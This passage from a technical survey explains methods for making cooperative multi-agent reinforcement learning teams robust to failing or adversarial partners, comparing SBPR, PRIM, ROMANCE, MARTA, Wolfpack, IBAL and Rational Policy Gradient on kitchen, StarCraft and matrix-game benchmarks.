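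The backward construction has another gap. It shows only that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour in a single state while keeping the rest of its policy, but the definition requires the whole policy to be the best one from every starting state. The two conditions are equivalent for ordinary returns, but can conflict when the power penalty is added. In the job example, the best plan from the start is to play X after a refusal, but once the refusal has happened, the best choice is Y. No policy is best from both states, and the partner always does best by finishing the job, so this game has no equilibrium in the sense Li and Dennis define. It does have an equilibrium in the weaker, state-by-state sense, in which the agent plays Y. A designer probably wants the weaker sense, since it keeps the agent careful after a partner has failed. SBPR's objective avoids the conflict because it is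 an ordinary expected return in a game where partners sometimes misbehave.

### Shared pots and private pots

Li and Dennis ran their main test in the two-recipe kitchen, which they call Close-Pot-Far-Pot. The cooks can make 7 soups per episode if they work as an assembly line at the shared pot, 9 if one uses the shared pot and the other its private pot, and 8 if both use their private pots. The 9-soup plan earns the most, but it exposes the cook at the shared pot to harm from its partner, which walks past with the wrong ingredient.

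The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs with λ = 0.25. Li and Dennis measured power with the exhaustive search and full rollouts described earlier, so these figures do not depend on the learned adversary.

| Training | Task reward | Power over cook 0 | Power over cook 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 ± 0.2 | 217.1 ± 47.9 | 203.8 ± 26.1 |
| SBPR | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 118.4 ± 40.3 | 71.1 ± 13.8 |
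| PRIM | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 9.2 | 76.6 ± 18.6 |

Both methods reduced power by more than half on average and cost about 10% of the task reward. One soup in nine is 11%, so the cooks had most likely moved from the nine-soup plan to the private pots. (Nine soups at 20 points each would come to 180. The reported rewards are lower, presumably because of discounting.)

Each power figure is a sum over 105 separate hypothetical deviations, so it does not measure the damage from any one of them. For cook 0, the average is about 2.1 per step for the baseline and 0.8 for PRIM. Some power must remain even with private pots, because the cooks share their reward. A partner that wastes a step delays its own soup, which lowers the ego agent's return too, and the ego agent cannot prevent this by moving to another pot.

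PRIM left its partner less power over cook 0 than SBPR did, but slightly more over cook 1. Li and Dennis attribute the advantage for cook 0 to PRIM's less noisy training data, but with five runs and a standard deviation of 40 for SBPR, the difference could also be chance. Although the kitchen results give little reason to think one method is better, they are good evidence that both work.

Moving to private pots reduced reward by 10.5 points and removed about 130 points of power for each cook. The move is therefore worthwhile for any λ above roughly 0.08, and the value used, 0.25, was well above that.

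### Explosions and rare deviations

In Explosion, a version of the kitchen with test tubes instead of pots, a wrong mixture loses 100,000 points, whereas a ruined soup is a minor accident. "Score" is the task reward minus λ times power. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.0001 because even a tiny weight on such a large loss is substantial.

| Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 | Score, agent 0 | Score, agent 1 |
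|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 | 90.7 | 80.5 |
| SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 | 75.2 | 97.1 |
| PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 | 94.2 | 94.2 |

PRIM removed nearly all the danger while losing the same 10% of task reward as before. SBPR's agents kept the full task reward, but it removed almost none of the danger, since the two agents' power added up to about 376,000, compared with 382,000 for the baseline. SBPR's higher score for agent 1 only means that agent 0 was more often the one in danger. Without the penalty, either agent may end up at the shared tube, which is also why the baseline's power varied so much from run to run, with standard deviations above 170,000.

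SBPR fails because the agent rarely sees a deviation during training. With p = 0.0001 and 105 steps, the adversary acts about once in 95 episodes, usually at a step when no explosion is possible. The baseline's power figures correspond to about two dangerous steps per episode for each agent. If every episode has two, SBPR's expected loss from explosions is 20 points per episode. But the loss is zero in nearly every episode and 100,000 in a very few, so its standard deviation is about 1,400. A batch of 1,000 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no explosion. Even an average over 20,000 episodes would have a standard error of 10 points, about as large as the reward the agents must give up to avoid the risk.

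PRIM tries the adversary's action at both dangerous steps in every episode and multiplies the result by λ. The agent loses the same 20 points on average, but it does so in every episode, so it can learn from a small batch which pot is safer. The explosion also shows up in the immediate reward rₐ, so PRIM can detect it without an accurate critic.

Frank, Mannor and Precup write in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* that learning is likely to be slow when rare but important events occur independently of what the agent does and training samples them at their natural rate. The interference in SBPR is such an event because its timing is random. A developer could make the adversary act more often and give those steps less weight in the update. PRIM is the extreme case of this approach, since it checks a deviation at every step.

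SBPR did better in Explosion than Li and Dennis had expected, but only after they adjusted PPO's settings extensively, including setting much tighter limits on each update. Depending on the settings, the agents either ignored power or settled on the assembly line, which avoids explosions but makes fewer products than the private tubes.

Even when deviations are common, random timing can waste them on states where they do little damage. Mguni and colleagues train a "Switcher" that chooses when a team member should fail and which one. Each failure carries a fixed penalty, so the Switcher learns to reserve failures for the states where they do the most damage. In a traffic game, these were mainly the junctions and the points where cars enter and leave. When Mguni and colleagues replaced the Switcher with a random trigger like SBPR's, their team did much worse in a simulated chase. A learned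 trigger changes the objective, though, because the frequency of deviations no longer corresponds to a chosen λ. The penalty per failure determines how cautious the team becomes instead.

### Choosing λ, and what the kitchens leave out

The right λ depends on the scale of the possible losses. In Close-Pot-Far-Pot, the private pots are worth using when λ is above about 0.08. In Explosion, the threshold is about 0.00008 for one agent and 0.00004 for the other. A developer who does not know in advance how bad the worst accident could be has little basis for choosing λ.

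In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) propose setting a minimum for the worst-case return and letting training find the weight λ. λ rises while the policy falls short of the minimum and declines once the policy meets it. They point out that a fixed λ is the special case with no adjustment. Their work concerns single agents whose observations an attacker alters, but the idea also applies to partners. In Attack-Defense, almost any fixed λ makes the agent always play X or always play Y. A developer who wants at least 1 in the worst case would do better with an even mixture of the two, which normally earns 2.5 and still earns 1 if the partner attacks. A fixed penalty allows that mixture only when λ is exactly one third, and even then it gives no reason to prefer it.

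All the multi-step results for trained behaviour come from two cooks in one floor plan, with one value of λ per version. Coin Division has four agents but lasts only one step. The problem with averaging power would matter more in a larger team.

Both cooks also see the whole kitchen, so the ego agent can observe immediately that its soup is ruined and start another. An agent with a narrower view might keep waiting for the ruined soup, so the same deviation would do more harm. That agent would also have to decide from memory how much to rely on its partner.

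The penalty covers only deviations that last one step, and Li and Dennis also measure success using one-step deviations. Private pots would protect a cook from a partner that keeps trying to spoil the cook's soup, because the partner can't reach them. But they would not help if the partner stopped cooking for good. The team would then lose about half of its reward, assuming each cook makes half of the eight soups.

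## How are teams trained against adversaries that act for many steps?

The power penalty also does not protect an agent in tasks where the agent can survive any single mistake but not two in a row, like the dead-end trap described earlier.

### Harmless alone, ruinous together

Suppose a cook can make soup in two ways. On an open stove, the soup earns a reward of 100, but a partner has to stir it at each of 50 steps. In a slow cooker, it earns 90 and needs no stirring. If the partner misses one stir on the stove, the soup starts to stick, but the next stir saves it. If the partner misses two in a row, the soup burns and earns nothing.

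| Pot on the stove | Return if the partner stirs | Return if it skips once, then stirs | One-step power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Sticking | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A partner that always stirs never lets the pot stick. The penalty sums the partner's power across the states visited in normal play, so here it is zero, and the cook chooses the stove whatever the value of λ. If the partner then stops stirring for just two steps, the cook loses everything, while the slow cooker would have guaranteed 90. Starting training from randomised states teaches the critic that a sticking pot is dangerous, but it doesn't fix the problem, because the cook chooses the stove before anything can stick.

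SBPR, which lets an adversary take over the partner's action at random steps, gives the danger little weight. If the adversary acts with probability 1% at each step, two skips in a row happen in about 0.5% of episodes, and the stove is still worth 99.5. The cook switches to the slow cooker only when the per-step probability reaches nearly 5%. Independent slips rarely happen in a row, but a partner that has broken down misses every stir. To prepare the cook for such a partner, the training adversary has to keep control for several steps, or at least choose each attack taking the next one into account.

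### Taking turns

The usual way to train against such an adversary is to alternate:

1. Freeze the team, and train the adversary to lower the team's return.
2. Freeze the adversary, and train the team against it.
3. Go back to step 1.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (2023), consider training that alternates between the adversary and the team. They prove that each half is an ordinary learning problem when the adversary has a fixed number of attacks. While the team is frozen, the adversary has the single-agent task described earlier, with the number of remaining attacks added to the state. While a deterministic adversary is frozen, the team has an ordinary cooperative task in which the attacks are part of the rules. Standard algorithms can therefore handle either half, but the theorems don't cover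 the alternation, which can cycle without converging.

Suppose a cook can make soup in a left or right shared pot, where each soup earns 20, or in a distant private pot, where each earns 15. An adversary can spoil one of the shared pots, and each side trains until it has a best response to the other.

| Round | Adversary learns to spoil | Cook learns to use | Return against this adversary | Return against the next one |
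|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left pot | Right pot | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | Right pot | Left pot | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | Left pot | Right pot | 20 | 0 |

The cook ends every round with a perfect score but never becomes any safer. It never learns to use the private pot because, against any one adversary, the other shared pot scores higher. If the cook trained against both adversaries, with one drawn at random for each episode, each shared pot would score 10 on average and the private pot would score more. So it helps to keep old adversaries and train against a mix of them.

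Keeping several adversaries is not enough if they all behave alike. Yuan and colleagues warn that a team can overfit to the kinds of attacker in the current group and forget those it met early in training. They compare their method with two older ones designed for single robots. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) alternates between training the agent and training one adversary. Its successor, RAP, trains a group of adversaries and draws one at random for each run.

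### Nudging a partner's actions

A cheaper approach has no separate adversary and so no turns to take. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, start from MADDPG, a method for continuous actions in which each agent's critic sees the actions of all the agents during training. Their version, M3DDPG, trains the critic toward

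**r + γ × min over a′ⱼ of Q(s′, a′ᵢ, a′ⱼ)**

where Q is the critic's estimate of agent i's return and a′ⱼ stands for the next actions of the other agents. The value of the next state already allows for a bad action there, the value of the state after that allows for another, and so on. In principle this covers the two missed stirs as well as a single mistake.

The difficulty is the minimum, because a proper search over continuous actions at every update would take too long. Li and colleagues replace the search with one step down the slope of the critic:

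**aⱼ\* = aⱼ − α × ∂Q/∂aⱼ**

The method moves each co-player's action a small step, of size α, in the direction that lowers the ego agent's estimated return fastest. This needs only one extra gradient calculation. With α = 0, the method is plain MADDPG. A small α leaves the action far from the real worst case, but a large one moves it beyond the region where the gradient accurately predicts the change in return. Li and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They also had to rescale the gradient because its size changed during training, which made learning very unstable.

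The M3DDPG experiments used four simple two-dimensional games, each with a small team and one opponent: sending a coded message past an eavesdropper, keeping an opponent away from a landmark, hiding which landmark is the target, and chasing a faster prey. After training, the team was frozen and a new opponent was trained from scratch to minimise the team's reward. M3DDPG teams kept more reward than MADDPG teams in all four games.

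The test opponent always replaced an opponent, though, never a teammate, so the result is only indirect evidence about partners. Li and colleagues did find that small changes to the teammates' actions during training improved the policies further, even though the teammates had no reason to cause harm.

A single step finds only a locally bad action. Suppose a partner usually pushes a box with a force of 0.6, which the critic values at 10. A force of 0.7 would lower the value to 9.9, and pulling with full force would lower it to 2, but a slight pull would raise it. At 0.6, the value falls as the push gets stronger, so the step moves toward 0.7, and training prepares the agent for a loss of 0.1 but not for the loss of 8.

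### An attack budget and an archive of attackers

ROMANCE, a method by Yuan and colleagues, gives the adversary less to learn. The adversary learns only when to attack and which team member to target, and a fixed rule makes that member take the action its own network values least. The adversary can force at most K actions per episode, because without a limit it could make the task impossible.

An attacker with a limited budget may use up its attacks in the first seconds of a battle and have none left for when they would do more harm. To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues penalise each attacker for deviating from a default rule of rarely attacking, so it attacks only when it expects a large effect.

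One method adds a second term to the training objective that rewards a group of attackers for choosing different victims in the same situation. In each generation, it also picks attackers from an archive, favouring the most damaging, and trains them further against the current team. It adds a new attacker to the archive if its behaviour differs enough from that of the most similar attacker already there. Otherwise, it keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, it removes the oldest attacker.

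Yuan and colleagues trained QMIX teams in six StarCraft II battles, with five runs each and budgets of four to eight attacks. They tested the teams against attackers from separate runs of the same generator. Averaged over the six battles, ROMANCE teams won 83% of games, compared with 70% for RAP, 58% for RARL, 53% for training against random attacks and 32% for ordinary training. With no attacks, ROMANCE teams won 96%, about the same as ordinarily trained teams, while RARL teams won 87%. Training against a single, increasingly specialised attacker therefore made the team somewhat worse at normal play.

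This test gives ROMANCE an advantage because its own generator produced the attackers. Its lead was smaller against attackers that struck at random, where it won 83% of games compared with 75% for ordinary training. In a battle where each side had two Stalkers and three Zealots, Yuan and colleagues also trained with a budget of K = 8 and then changed the budget. The table gives the percentage of games won.

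| Training | K = 6 | K = 8 | K = 10 | K = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59 | 27 | 12 | 3 |
| Random attacks | 69 | 48 | 26 | 10 |
| RARL | 73 | 56 | 38 | 19 |
| RAP | 82 | 64 | 43 | 14 |
| ROMANCE | 90 | 82 | 67 | 42 |

Protection declines gradually as the number of attacks exceeds the number used in training. ROMANCE teams also learn visibly different tactics from ordinary teams. In one battle, an attack draws a soldier away from its unit. An ordinary team continues the assault without it, while the ROMANCE team falls back and waits for the soldier to return. When an attack stops the medical unit from healing, the ROMANCE team's healthy soldiers move forward to shield the wounded.

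### Choosing the moment and the victims

A budget limits the number of attacks directly. MARTA, the method of Mguni and colleagues, can also use a budget, but its main version uses the fixed penalty per failure described earlier. The Switcher's reward is the negative of the team's reward, minus a penalty c for each step of failure it causes. A separate adversarial policy chooses the failing member's actions. As c falls towards zero, MARTA becomes ordinary training against an adversary that attacks at every step, which tends to make teams too cautious.

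The fee can also hide dangers that take several steps. Burning the soup on the stove requires two skipped stirs, so the Switcher incurs a fee of 2c to do 100 points of harm. If c is 60, the total fee of 120 exceeds the harm, so the Switcher has no reason to burn the soup and the cook never learns that the stove is risky. With the same c, the Switcher would still ruin a soup worth 100 if one action were enough.

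In MARTA's actor-critic version, a failure can continue from one step to the next until a random draw ends it. Mguni and colleagues list probabilities from 0.5 to 0.95 for that draw, so a failure lasts at most two steps on average unless the Switcher picks the same member again. MARTA trains the team, the Switcher and the adversarial policies together instead of in turns. Mguni and colleagues prove that a Q-learning version converges with value tables and linear approximations, but their proof doesn't cover neural networks.

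They tested it with three runs per setting, injecting faults at random. With QMIX as the base method, MARTA raised the final return from −54.2 to −48.2 in the traffic game, from 395 to 480 in the simulated chase and from 0.65 to 0.94 in a game where agents gather food together. The largest gain they report is 116.7%, in a StarCraft battle with three soldiers on each side and a simpler base method, where the return rose from 2.57 to 5.57. This gain is also one of the least certain, because the standard deviations were 3.14 and 1.74, so with three runs the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

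The protected teams were still very vulnerable to faults. In the battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots, MARTA raised QMIX's return from 4.87 to 6.08. Lin and colleagues' undisturbed team averaged 20 in a battle with the same units, so if the two experiments use the same scale, the protected team still lost most of its reward to faults.

Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with EIR, a defence that treats each teammate as possibly hostile and infers which ones are. The two did about equally well when the same member failed in training and testing, but MARTA did better when any member could fail at any step. In the chase game, a version of MARTA built on MADDPG beat M3DDPG.

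MARTA and ROMANCE both attack one agent at a time, which leaves its teammates free to help. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that targets the helpers too. The attacker first forces one randomly chosen agent to take a bad action. For the next three steps, it controls the teammates that would normally respond by healing the victim or moving to guard it.

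To find those teammates, Lee and colleagues calculate how much the first strike lowers the team's estimated return. They then calculate how each teammate's value estimates would change after one learning step in response. The teammates whose preferred actions would change most become the next targets. Choosing them this way did more harm than choosing the agents nearest the victim.

The attacker also chooses when to start. It uses a network trained on recorded play to predict how the battle would unfold, then estimates the total damage of a four-step attack from each possible starting point over the next 20 steps. It is more likely to start at points with higher estimates, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it prefers them. If it always picked the most damaging moment, the team would learn to defend only that moment.

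The table gives win rates averaged over the same six battles, with five runs each. WALL is the team trained against Wolfpack attacks.

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
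| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL did best in every column, including the one for the attackers used to train the ROMANCE teams. Training against random attacks protected teams from Wolfpack slightly better than ROMANCE did. Training against attackers that strike one agent at a time, even sophisticated ones, seems to do little to prepare a team for losing several agents at once.

Wolfpack's attacks aren't strictly comparable with ROMANCE's, because ROMANCE's budget limits the number of forced actions, while Wolfpack's limits the number of steps with an attack, however many agents it controls in each. In the battle with eight soldiers on each side, the attacker goes after three helpers, so one attack uses four steps of the budget but can force 10 actions, one by the initial target and three by each helper. Some of the extra harm must come from the extra actions. Targeting also matters,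 since choosing the helpers and starting times at random did less harm.

Training against the most damaging attacker did not produce the most robust teams. Lee and colleagues chose the first victim to maximize damage instead of choosing at random. This made the attack slightly stronger in one of two battles, but the resulting teams were less robust, probably because they had seen less varied attacks. In the eight-soldier battle, training with attacks on four helpers instead of three also made the team worse, because too little of the team was left to learn from.

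### Teams prepared for the wrong attack

ROMANCE and Wolfpack both choose harmful actions by picking those with the lowest estimated value. These estimates are least reliable for actions the team rarely takes, and QMIX distorts them further by the way it combines the members' values. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), reports that such attacks often make a soldier shuffle back and forth, even though other actions would do more harm.

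The 2026 method, IBAL, ignores the team's return and tries to break the connection between its members. At the start of each episode it splits the team at random into two groups. It then uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to find out how strongly the groups influence each other. The attack has two parts:

- It blanks out the parts of each agent's observations that carry the most information about the other group.
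- With some probability, it forces members of the smaller group to take the actions that reveal least about what the larger group is doing.

In the eight-soldier battle, the second part makes soldiers retreat. The probability of forced actions starts low, and its upper limit grows by 10% at a time as long as the team's success rate is at least 80%.

IBAL's attacker is not an adversary in the strict sense, because its objective doesn't reward it for lowering the team's return. It lowers the return anyway, because the team depends on coordination. The table shows win rates averaged over the six battles. The last column shows the win rate with no attacker and one randomly chosen unit missing from the start.

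| Training | No attack | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack | IBAL's attack | One unit missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97 | 68 | 40 | 6 | 25 |
| ROMANCE | 98 | 89 | 64 | 14 | 40 |
| WALL | 98 | 92 | 92 | 14 | 38 |
| IBAL | 99 | 93 | 86 | 86 | 80 |

IBAL's new kind of attack cut WALL's win rate in these battles from 98% to 14%, a year after WALL appeared to have solved the problem. The attack also hides what the agents can see, and neither ROMANCE nor WALL teams had trained with hidden observations. The hidden observations probably caused some of the drop, and that part would have happened even if every teammate had behaved perfectly.

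The last column is a fairer comparison, since none of the teams had trained with a missing unit. In the eight-soldier battle, IBAL won 87% of games with one soldier missing, compared with 25% for WALL and 13% for ordinary training. In the three-soldier battle, where one missing soldier is a third of the team, IBAL won only 25% of games and every other method won 3% or less.

Lee and colleagues found that this result required both parts of the attack. They also describe how the teams behave differently. For example, when an attack drives the medical unit away, wounded soldiers walk to it for healing and then return to the fight.

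The advantage carried over to other games, though its size varied. In a food-gathering game with ten agents, IBAL's attack reduced the success rate of ordinary teams from 97% to 56%, but IBAL teams only dropped from 96% to 95%. The attack weakened IBAL teams much more in a newer version of the StarCraft test, which randomises the units and their starting positions. In one five-against-five battle, their win rate fell from 78% to 49% under attack, while the win rate of ordinary teams fell from 61% to 11%.

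### Learned and fixed exploiters

All these comparisons change the attacker's goal, budget, targets and way of learning at once. *Learning to Contest* isolates whether the attacker needs to learn at all. Six agents share a resource for 100 steps. At each step one unit arrives, and every agent either claims it or yields. If only one agent claims the unit, it gets all of it. If several claim it, a fraction c of the unit is wasted and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent with the least.

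The free-rider in this game seeks its own gain, and the others' loss is a side effect. The study measures its advantage as

**ρ = free-rider's share of everything delivered ÷ its fair share**

With six agents, the fair share is one sixth. A ρ of 1 means the free-rider got no more than that, and a ρ of 6 means it took everything. ρ measures how unequally the resource is divided, not harm as defined earlier, because it leaves out whatever the agents waste by fighting over the resource.

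The study trained one set of teams against a scripted free-rider that always claims. It trained another against a league, a growing pool of free-riders in which each new one learns to exploit the current team. The first two result columns give ρ for a new free-rider trained against each finished team. The last column comes from a separate test of league-trained teams against the scripted free-rider.

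| Waste c | Trained against the script | Trained against the league | League-trained, facing the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

Training with the league cut the newly trained free-rider's share of the resource from between 32% and 37% to between 20% and 25%. Other ways of training the free-riders did about as well. With one learning free-rider, a group of four or the league, ρ averaged around 1.48 at c = 0.3 and between 1.18 and 1.46 at c = 0.5. The comparison covered only these two levels of waste, with five runs each, so it doesn't establish that a single learning free-rider would be enough when contests waste more.

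At c = 0.9 in the last column, the simplest possible free-rider, a script that ignores punishment, took about 66% of the resource from a team that had held a trained free-rider to 20%. The trained free-rider had learned that the team would punish it by contesting its claims, so it claimed almost nothing for the first three quarters of the episode, then claimed on about 65% of the remaining steps, when little time was left for punishment. The team gains almost nothing by punishing the script, because at c = 0.9 a contest gives each of two claimers only 0.05 of a unit.

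League training therefore deterred selfish free-riders but did not protect the team from stubborn ones. The comparison between learned and fixed opponents used only the free-rider that could be deterred. An adversary trained to minimise the other agents' return would have no reason to stop claiming units, because each claim either takes a unit from the others or wastes most of it. It would probably have found the script's strategy, which the self-interested free-rider missed.

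## Why does an unrestricted adversary teach a cooperative agent so little?

Punishment does not deter an adversary trained to minimise the other agents' return, because its own reward is not part of its objective. For the same reason, it will wreck a shared task when that does the most harm, which is usually the case. The ego agent then gets the same low return whatever it does.

### A column of minus ones

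*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a one-step game. The ego agent chooses a row, the adversary chooses a column, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent plays A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Ego agent plays B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

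An adversary that minimises the ego agent's return learns to play E. If the ego agent then plays A with probability p, its expected return is −p − (1 − p) = −1. This doesn't depend on p, so the gradient is zero and the learning algorithm has no signal for how to change p.

Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, meaning that the training objective makes an agent act against its own incentive in the underlying game. The adversary shares the ego agent's reward, so it also gets −1. It would do better with C or D against either row.

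The adversary still measures the danger correctly, since a hostile partner could force a return of −1, but the ego agent can't use that information to choose between A and B. In the Attack-Defense game, by contrast, a partner's worst action leaves the ego agent with 0 if it plays X and 2 if it plays Y, so the ego agent can learn from an unrestricted adversary that Y does better against the attack.

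In the Cramped Room kitchen, an unrestricted adversary stands in front of the plate dispenser. The other cook can't get a plate, so nobody serves any soup.

Sabotage also appears when researchers only want a varied set of partners. One method trains agents to score well with their own partners and badly with the other agents in the set, on the assumption that agents that score badly together have different strategies. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* that the agents can learn to recognise an agent they didn't train with as a partner and deliberately ruin the game. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, they play cards that can't legally score.

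*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measured this behaviour in a simple game by adding a boundary that ends the episode when crossed, so an agent could get a low mixed score just by leaving. The study trained eight agents with each of several methods and counted how often they left early. Its own method, XPM-Sim, produced fewer early exits than two older methods, LIPO and CoMeDi.

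Some remedies make it harder for an agent to tell whether it is playing with its own partner or a stranger. Lauffer and colleagues give a one-step game in which this can't work, because the agents have nothing to observe and still gain from sabotage. Two pairs of agents each score 1 when partners play together and 0 when the pairs are mixed. Each pair can instead use actions that score 0.9 together and −1 with a stranger. If the training objective is a pair's own score minus 0.25 times the mixed score, switching to these actions raises it from 1 to 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15.

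### Harm that pays

In a zero-sum game, the adversary gains whatever the ego agent loses, so the policy that harms the ego agent most is also the adversary's best response. The robot that beat a runner by lying on the ground was playing to win. A real opponent has an incentive to copy it, so the runner's designers need to know about the weakness.

Even in games that are not zero-sum, an agent can gain by harming its partner. Lauffer and colleagues include a version of Chicken in which, if one driver swerves and the other drives on, the one who swerves gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both drive on, each gets −10. Against a driver who swerves, an adversary that minimizes its partner's payoff will drive on, and so will one that only maximizes its own. Training against an adversary that drives on teaches the ego agent to swerve and accept the −1.

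### When a pure minimiser still helps

*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compares its training method with six baselines, one of which uses an unrestricted adversary. In this baseline, called Minimax Return, the ego agent and a return-minimising teammate take turns training. The paper tests the trained ego agents with 9 to 13 unfamiliar but competent partners in each of six tasks, with six training runs per method.

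Five of the six tasks were the original kitchens, and the sixth was a foraging game in which the agents could collect food only by working together. The table shows average returns for the kitchens and the percentage of food collected for the foraging game.

| Task | Can one agent score alone? | Minimax Return | Range of the other five baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Yes | 258.6 | 168.3–186.2 |
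| Cramped Room | Yes, unless its partner blocks it | 107.9 | 85.8–145.2 |
| Counter Circuit | Yes, unless its partner blocks it | 64.6 | 44.8–75.3 |
| Coordination Ring | Yes, unless its partner blocks it | 77.9 | 66.8–111.6 |
| Forced Coordination | No | 36.3 | 50.5–103.5 |
| Foraging | No | 19.0 | 63.8–85.8 |

Minimax Return did best where the ego agent could work alone and worst where it needed a partner. In Asymmetric Advantages, it beat ROTATE, which averaged 251.7. The cooks there work in separate halves of the kitchen, and each half has everything needed to make and serve soup. Wang and colleagues watched the trained agents and saw that the adversary couldn't reduce the ego agent's return to zero or stop it from learning to do the whole job itself.

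This independence isn't ideal even in that kitchen, because the onions are closer to the pots in one half and the serving counter is closer in the other, so the best pairs have one cook fill the pots and the other serve. The Minimax Return agents did well with scripted partners that kept to fixed roles and with somewhat hostile partners, but less well with cooperative partners from ordinary joint training.

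In Forced Coordination, a hostile partner can prevent any soup from being made. The ego agent may still have learned a little from the small bonuses that Wang and colleagues gave during training for steps such as picking up an onion.

The same contrast appeared with partners that imitate recorded human players. In Asymmetric Advantages, Minimax Return agents paired with these imitators scored 73% of what two imitators score together, the highest share of the seven methods. In Forced Coordination, they scored 25%, the lowest.

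### A sensible partner for somebody

Lauffer and colleagues restrict the adversary to policies that would be a sensible choice with at least one possible partner:

**minimise Uᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ) over πⱼ, subject to πⱼ ∈ BR(π′) for some π′**

Here πᵢ is the ego agent's policy, πⱼ is the adversary's, and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to an imagined partner π′. The rationality constraint allows the adversary to be a terrible partner for the ego agent, as long as its policy is a best response to some other partner.

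In the game with the column of minus ones, C is a best response to A, and D is a best response to B. E is never a best response, because C earns more than E against either row. So the constraint leaves the adversary with C, D and mixtures of the two.

If the ego agent plays A with probability p, it gets p when the adversary plays C and 1 − p when the adversary plays D. The adversary will choose whichever gives the lower return, so the ego agent does best with p = ½, which guarantees it 0.5. Unlike the loss from E, the losses from C and D can be reduced by changing how the ego agent plays. For example, an ego agent that always plays A gets 0 once the adversary switches to D, and it can raise that return by playing B more often.

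The even mixture is a safe choice when neither player can see the other's choice in advance, but it earns only half of what a well-matched pair could get. In a longer game, the ego agent may be able to avoid much of this loss by watching its partner and adapting.

In a zero-sum game, the constraint changes nothing because the most harmful policy is already a best response to the ego agent, so the ego agent can serve as π′.

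### Rational Policy Gradient, step by step

Checking the constraint directly would mean searching through all possible partners for one that suits the adversary. Rational Policy Gradient avoids this search by training such a partner, called a manipulator. The adversary, which Lauffer and colleagues call a base agent, learns to maximize its reward with the manipulator. The manipulator learns to behave in a way that leads the adversary to harm the ego agent.

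The method attacks a fixed ego agent as follows:

1. Make a temporary copy of the adversary.
2. Let the copy play with the manipulator and take one or more learning steps towards higher reward.
3. Pair the updated copy with the ego agent and measure the ego agent's return.
4. Work out how a small change in the manipulator would have altered the copy's learning, and through it the ego agent's return. Change the manipulator in the direction that lowers that return.
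5. Discard the copy, then let the real adversary take one learning step with the manipulator.

The designer also trains the ego agent, which needs no manipulator because it already learns to maximise its own return. The designer can discard all the manipulators when training ends.

Step 4 uses opponent shaping, a technique in which one learner takes into account how its own behaviour affects what another will learn. With a single learning step in step 2, the two calculations are

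**θ′ = θ + α∇_θ U(θ, φ)**

**φ ← φ − β∇_φ Uᵢ(πᵢ, θ′)**

where θ stands for the adversary's parameters and φ for the manipulator's, α and β are step sizes, and U is the adversary's own reward with the manipulator. The manipulator never plays with the ego agent. It affects the ego agent's return only through θ′, so the second calculation has to follow the gradient back through the adversary's learning step.

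In the small matrix game, for example, suppose the ego agent always plays A. Let q be the probability that the adversary plays D instead of C, and let m be the probability that the manipulator plays B instead of A. The adversary's expected reward with the manipulator is mq + (1 − m)(1 − q), which changes by 2m − 1 per unit of q. With a step size of 0.1, one learning step therefore adds 0.1 × (2m − 1) to q.

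The ego agent's return is 1 − q, so the manipulator benefits from a higher q. Raising m by 0.1 makes q 0.02 higher after the adversary's next step, so the manipulator plays B more often. If both probabilities start at 0.5 and the manipulator raises m to 0.7, the adversary's next step takes q to 0.54. Repeating this eventually teaches the adversary to play D every time, which earns the adversary 1 with a manipulator that plays B and leaves the ego agent with 0. No choice of m would teach the adversary to play E, because E always earns it less than C.

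When the ego agent learns too, the two sides can keep switching actions in response to each other, like the cook in the earlier example who kept switching pots. Lauffer and colleagues found that the matrix game settled at the even mixture when step 2 included more learning steps, which let the manipulator anticipate that the ego agent would respond to a change. In rock-paper-scissors, this took more than eight steps.

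### Partner-play regularisation

An adversary that trains only with its manipulator may not learn how to behave around the ego agent. For instance, it might freeze in an unfamiliar part of the kitchen and lower the ego agent's return through incompetence. The manipulator could then succeed by keeping the adversary's experience narrow, and that success would reveal nothing about the ego agent's strategy.

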